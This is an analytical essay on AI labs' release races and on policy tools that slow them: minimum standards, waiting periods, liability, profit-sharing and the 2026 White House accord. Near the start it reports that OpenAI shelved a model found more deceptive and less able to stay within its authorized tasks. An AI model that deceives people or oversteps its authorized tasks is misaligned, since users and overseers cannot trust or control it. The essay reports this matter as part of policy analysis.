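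In September 2026, despite the pressure to race, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

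In this case, fear of a rival didn't override the test results. But OpenAI may not have given up much. Customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could have been liable for what the model did. The next model was less than two months away, so the company also risked only a short period of lost sales. We can't tell from this decision what OpenAI would do if fixing the problem took a year.

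These cases are also not a random sample, because labs have an incentive to announce that they held a model back, and reporters are drawn to stories like a "Code Red". If a lab cut a week of testing because a rival was about to release, outsiders might never find out.

### Releasing to defenders first

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November while it watched for misuse. It had little commercial competition at the time, so it gave up little by waiting.

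Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a harder test, because Anthropic had strong rivals by then. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete a simulated multi-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic described Project Glasswing, the program that gave partners access to the model, as a way to secure critical software. Mozilla, a partner with access, used the model to find and fix 271 security flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model.

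*The Oracle's Gambit* explains why the order of access could matter. In its model, a software maker and an attacker work on the same flaws, and each attempts one step each week. The attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The software maker has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker can also study the patch to learn how to attack users who haven't installed it yet.

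If both sides get a better AI model at the same time, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. If the defender gets the model first, it can finish patches while the attacker is still using an older one. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the lab's best choice is to give the defender a 24-week head start, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

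These lengths depend on how much the lab loses by waiting, which *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes rather than estimates. One unit of loss or benefit is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that no user has patched. The 24-week head start is worth 3.48 units to defenders, and the lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total. If competition raised the loss to 0.15 a week, the total would be 3.6, and the lab would do better to release to everyone at once than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile.

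The lab in this model also counts the defenders' whole gain as its own. A more commercial lab that counted only a third of that gain would value the head start at 1.16, slightly less than the 1.2 it costs. Staged release may therefore need either a lab that cares about other people's security or customers who will pay for early access.

The model leaves out other labs, but restricting a system gives defenders a head start only until a rival releases a similar one to everyone. If that happened after eight weeks, attackers would use the rival's system, and Anthropic would have little reason to keep restricting its own.

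The estimates of what each AI model can do are another weak point, because they come from five simulated experts that all run on the same language model, GPT-5.1, and could easily make the same mistake.

Defenders also have to use a head start well. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's results depend most on how quickly it can write and test patches. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If fixing flaws takes this long, a head start of a few months may protect less software than the model predicts.

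A lab trying to preempt its rivals could still restrict a release, because it can show that it is ahead and win important customers without selling to everyone. Anthropic may also have lacked the compute to serve a large new model to all its users, or worried about liability for attacks. Any of these reasons could have led it to restrict the release, whether or not it was concerned for the public.

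### How to tell preemption from other motives

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a median gap of one week between a rival's release and the leading developer's next one, but this could be a coincidence. If rivals together released a model every ten days on average, at random, the median gap would also be a week. With four rivals, each would release a model about every six weeks. The short gap is therefore evidence of a reaction only if rivals release less often than that.

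Better evidence would come from how a lab changes its plans when something happens. The main explanations predict different responses:

| Event | Preemption | Ordinary competition for customers | Demand | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab learns that a rival will release soon | Release moves earlier | Little change until customers can switch | No change | No change |
| The rival releases first | Lab takes more time | Lab hurries to win customers back | No change | No change |
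| More customers ask for the new system | Little change | Little change | Release moves earlier | No change |
| Tests find a serious problem | Delay only if the risk of being beaten is small | Delay if customers would notice | Delay if customers can wait | Delay until the lab fixes it |

The clearest difference is in what a lab does after losing a race. A lab that was hurrying only to be first should slow down, while one that is losing customers should speed up. Repeated releases make this difference harder to see, because a lab that loses one race may immediately start hurrying to win the next.

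To use this test, researchers would need each lab's internal records of the planned release date, every change to it, when the lab learned of a rival's plans, and what it gave up to release earlier. Moving engineers from another product could be ordinary competition, but dropping already scheduled safety tests in the week the lab heard about a rival's launch would point to preemption.

Researchers could also compare different kinds of AI product, as *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* compares towns. If a lab releases early to deter competitors, it should hurry most on products where one or two other developers are still deciding whether to compete, and less where nobody else is interested or many rivals will enter anyway. This comparison works only for deterrence, because a lab that wants to sign up users before a rival does may hurry even when it can't keep anyone out of the market.

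The most convincing evidence of preemption would come from an accident that delays a lab's rival but doesn't affect the lab's own system or customers, such as a fire at the rival's data center. Demand and the lab's technical readiness would stay the same, and only the threat of being beaten would change. If the lab then postponed its release and ran tests it had planned to skip, its decision would be hard to explain without preemption.

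## Rules that change the incentive to be first

A rule can slow the race by lowering the leader's payoff, raising the follower's, or setting the earliest date at which anyone may release. A rule that changes both payoffs in the same proportion does not change the preemption date.

### Minimum standards

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* proposes a quality standard that every system must meet before release. In the release example, quality depends only on development time, so the standard sets an earliest release date. Since no lab can release before that date, none has to hurry to beat a rival to an earlier release.

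If the regulator sets the standard at the date that is best for society, 2.64 years, both labs release that day and split the market. Each gets 0.357, a quarter more than the 0.286 it gets from racing when the leader's share is 60 percent.

The paper states that any weaker standard still improves on having no rule, provided it is stricter than the quality the race produces. That depends on its assumption that both labs would otherwise release at the preemption date. If one leads at 0.72 years and the other follows at 2.40, a weak standard slightly increases the harm:

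| Earliest date allowed | Releases | Harm from both releases, in today's money | Payoff to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.72 and 2.40 years | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| 1.0 years | Both at 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.286 |
| 1.5 years | Both at 1.5 | 0.086 | 0.334 |
| 2.40 years | Both at 2.40 | 0.013 | 0.358 |
| 2.64 years | Both at 2.64 | 0.008 | 0.357 |
| 4.0 years | Both at 4.0 | below 0.001 | 0.329 |

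If a standard bars release before one year, a lab gains about as much by releasing on the first permitted day and splitting the market as it does by following later. Both labs therefore release at one year, and the public gets two fairly crude systems instead of one crude system and one mature one.

Above that level, a standard that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lax. If revenue measures the whole benefit to users, society loses 0.085 when the standard allows release a year too early and 0.030 when it delays release a year too long. This would change if users gained much more from a system than they paid for it.

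Real regulators also have to define quality. According to the paper, the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the technical standards behind its AI Act, and a standard nobody can define precisely may only delay release. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that set safety requirements for frontier developers. The 2025 law that replaced it requires disclosure but not quality testing, so it sets no earliest release date.

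### A standard in one country

A country can apply a standard to its own labs or to everything sold there. Suppose a standard that covers only domestic labs prevents one of the two labs in the example from releasing before 2.64 years. The other lab can then release at 2.40 years, the date it prefers, without risk of being preempted. The bound lab gets 0.285, almost exactly what it would have earned in the race, because racing would have used up the leader's extra profit. If two labs were outside the country, they would still race each other.

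Suppose instead that the rule covers sales in a country with a fifth of the customers. If labs can sell a crude system elsewhere and a better one in that country later, they keep racing in the other markets, and the first release still comes at 0.72 years.

The result changes if each lab has only one system and can't improve it after release. A lab that released a crude system would lose the regulated market to its rival. Leading would be worth at most 0.343 and following 0.371, so both labs would wait until year 2.64. Labs update their models constantly, so the case where they can improve a system after release is more realistic.

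### Mandatory waiting periods

A regulator might instead make labs wait a fixed time between announcing that a system is finished and releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* argues that this backfires if labs can't change the system during the wait, because they announce earlier to keep their place in the race and release worse systems on the same date as before.

The proof doesn't support this. Suppose a lab announces after t years and has to wait d more. With a 60 percent leader's share, leading is worth

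0.6 × exp(−0.1(t + d)) × q(t),

and following is worth

0.4 × exp(−0.1(2.40 + d)) × q(2.40).

The wait multiplies both payoffs by exp(−0.1d). Dividing by this factor leaves the original condition for the preemption date, so the leader still announces at 0.72 years. The same division in the paper's appendix gives the original condition, but the appendix then states that labs announce earlier by the length of the wait.

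With a six-month wait, the first system therefore comes out at 1.22 years with the same quality, 0.51, and does the same harm half a year later. Each lab's payoff falls by 5 percent. In the paper's example, where the leader's share is 70 percent, society's payoff without a rule is −0.587. According to the paper, a wait of about ten weeks lowers it to −1.144. With the corrected date, the same wait raises it slightly, to −0.576, because it postpones a net loss.

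The paper also says that a wait would improve quality if labs could keep working during the review. But labs would then announce earlier. With a six-month wait, the leader would announce at 0.22 years, continue development and release at 0.72 years, the same time as with no rule. A wait longer than 0.72 years would delay the first release, but only because it would act as a minimum standard.

A waiting period can still be useful if someone uses the time well, for example if the reviewer finds a dangerous flaw or software makers patch their products. A six-month wait that applied only to the leader would also slow the race a little, moving the preemption date from 0.72 to 0.78 years.

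Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI (2026) objected in September that the voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier systems was confidential. Secrecy makes such a framework less effective at restraining a race, because a lab can stop rushing only if it knows that its rivals have to wait too.

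### Taxes and liability

A tax on harm reduces the leader's payoff more than the follower's, because the leader's system is cruder. In the release example, a tax equal to the harm has the same effect as giving both labs a weight of 1 on harm, and delays the first release from 0.72 to 1.17 years. A tax of twenty times the harm would delay it only to 2.28 years, still earlier than society's best date. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* therefore recommends combining a tax with a standard.

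Tan considers liability for the lab that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the liability doesn't cancel when a lab compares leading with following, as the shared disaster does. If the follower gets none of the prize, the lab would rather lead once the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π) × liability] / π.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each lab 50. Without liability, the labs deploy once the prize reaches 11.1. Liability of 100, the two labs' combined loss, raises this threshold to 22.2, where deployment breaks even for them together. As explained earlier, a lone lab may need less than full liability.

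Tan concludes that liability of this size eliminates the range of prizes in which labs deploy at an expected loss, but the liability only shifts that range. The leader must now cover its liability as well as its own loss, so it breaks even at a prize of 27.8. At a prize of 25, it expects to lose 2.5 by leading and 5 by following, so it still deploys at a loss to itself. If the liability payment counts as a transfer, the labs' combined payoff at that prize is positive, which is an improvement.

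Collecting the money is harder, because a disaster could bankrupt the lab or kill everyone. Tan therefore proposes that the lab deposit the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and lose the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong.

Tan acknowledges that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But the formula is for a deposit that the lab loses only if the system is unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance here. Under Tan's proposed trigger, a lab that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A deposit of 10 would then discourage uncertified deployment as much as liability of 100. This trigger doesn't solve the problem for the largest disasters, and it would work only if the certifier were competent and independent.

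### Sharing the prize

Tan also proposes a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will share its profits. This lowers the leader's payoff and raises the follower's. The share the follower needs is

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is 25 percent in the example. Unlike liability, this closes the range completely, because the prize at which a lab would rather lead and the prize at which leading breaks even are then both 22.2.

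A regulator using this approach also needs to know less about the size of the disaster. If a disaster cost each lab 500 instead of 50, the follower's share would rise to 45 percent, and it would not exceed half for a disaster of any size. The two measures can also be combined. If the follower gets 10 percent of the prize, liability of 60 has the same effect on the date as liability of 100 with no sharing.

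Equal sharing instead makes each lab prefer to follow, even when the system is safe and valuable, because the leader pays the deployment cost of 10 and then receives the same half as its rival. The labs would have to reimburse the leader to avoid waiting for each other indefinitely.

The promise to share may also be hard to enforce. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival economically and militarily, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. Labs could exchange shares in each other before anyone wins, but that would make them less independent as competitors.

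Tan also considers monitoring. A lab that can verify that its rival is far from deployment can wait. Near the end of the race, however, a lab that is behind could deploy an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is almost ready. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of safety practices:

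- controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities and its alignment;
- an internal team responsible for those controls;
- an external auditor who checks them;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies already followed several of the practices.

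Because the accord leaves speed free, it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, and writing the four layers into law wouldn't change that.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. Suppose every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute. This would make the race safer, and therefore make speed more attractive, so the labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. If audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but the labs would speed up and bring it to 66 percent.

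Gan's model probably overstates how much the labs would speed up. With 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capabilities, they would have none left for serving customers. They accept this only because the model leaves out customer revenue, which a real lab would need to pay for its data centers.

In the model, even a moderate speed limit does more. The best common rule that delays the labs' arrival by no more than a year would limit capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and cut the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. The rule would have to bind everybody, and inspectors would need to see how each lab uses its compute. The accord's auditors check safety controls instead, and the labs don't have to publish the findings.

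### Publishing capability findings at once

Gan finds that requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule with no limit on the delay. All the labs would then work from the same knowledge and reach each new capability together, so none could improve its chance of winning the prize by doing more research.

Publication also removes the other reason labs rush, which is that each ignores the harm its research does to the others. When labs share findings, one lab's research brings every lab's arrival forward, so that lab's own benefit from speed shrinks in the same proportion as the harm it bears. The labs then slow their research to an average of 0.06 percent of compute, the share that is best for them jointly.

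This requires labs to publish everything immediately. If they published three months late, a lab could get three months ahead of two otherwise equal rivals, which in Gan's model raises its chance of winning from 33 to about 38 percent. Labs would also have a reason to keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Gan models only the danger of losing control of AI, so the calculation leaves out the risk that criminals might use the findings. That risk is a strong objection to publishing everything, though it doesn't apply to most safety findings.

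The effect may be different if only one lab publishes. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* suggests that a trailing lab might release its model openly to weaken the leader's hold on customers, as Meta did with Llama. Expecting this, the leader might hurry to earn what it can before the open model is released.

### Agreements between labs

Labs could also agree among themselves on a release date or a speed limit. Suppose two labs agree to release each generation of models together at 2.40 years. A lab that releases a day early gets 60 percent of the market instead of 50, a gain of 0.07. If its rival responds by racing in every later generation, the lab loses 0.07 each time. It should therefore keep the agreement if it values all the later generations together more than the current one.

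*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* says that a larger first-mover advantage makes such agreements harder to keep. But in this version, a larger advantage makes no difference, because it increases the gain from cheating and the loss from later races equally. An agreement is weakest when the labs expect one generation to decide everything, since the threat of future races then does little to deter cheating. Tan expects the most dangerous race in the same circumstances.

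This agreement could look like a cartel to an antitrust authority, because it raises each lab's payoff by 25 percent and makes customers wait 20 months longer for the first system. American law treats price-fixing agreements as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts applying the "rule of reason" instead weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this rule to qualifying research ventures and to work on industry standards.

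An agreement on how to test models for dangerous capabilities therefore looks easier to defend than one to do less research, which restricts competition directly. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but notes that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A government rule would avoid much of this problem, since the labs wouldn't have to agree with each other.

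Smaller companies have a further reason to worry about rules that the largest labs help to write. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the federal review framework came out of a White House meeting with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that smaller labs were unhappy with it. A certification process with a fixed cost would also favor large labs. In the release example, a cost of 0.05 at 2.64 years would take 14 percent of the payoff of a lab with half the market, but 35 percent of the payoff of a newcomer with a fifth of the market.

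A speed limit on AI development may or may not protect the leading labs, depending on what it limits. If every lab may spend only a certain share of its compute on research, the leader keeps its lead, and a newcomer with less compute falls further behind. A cap on the capability of the most advanced systems slows only the labs at the frontier, so the others can catch up. Leading labs that prefer the first kind of limit may be protecting their position, but accepting the second is harder to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out, because it means giving up their lead.
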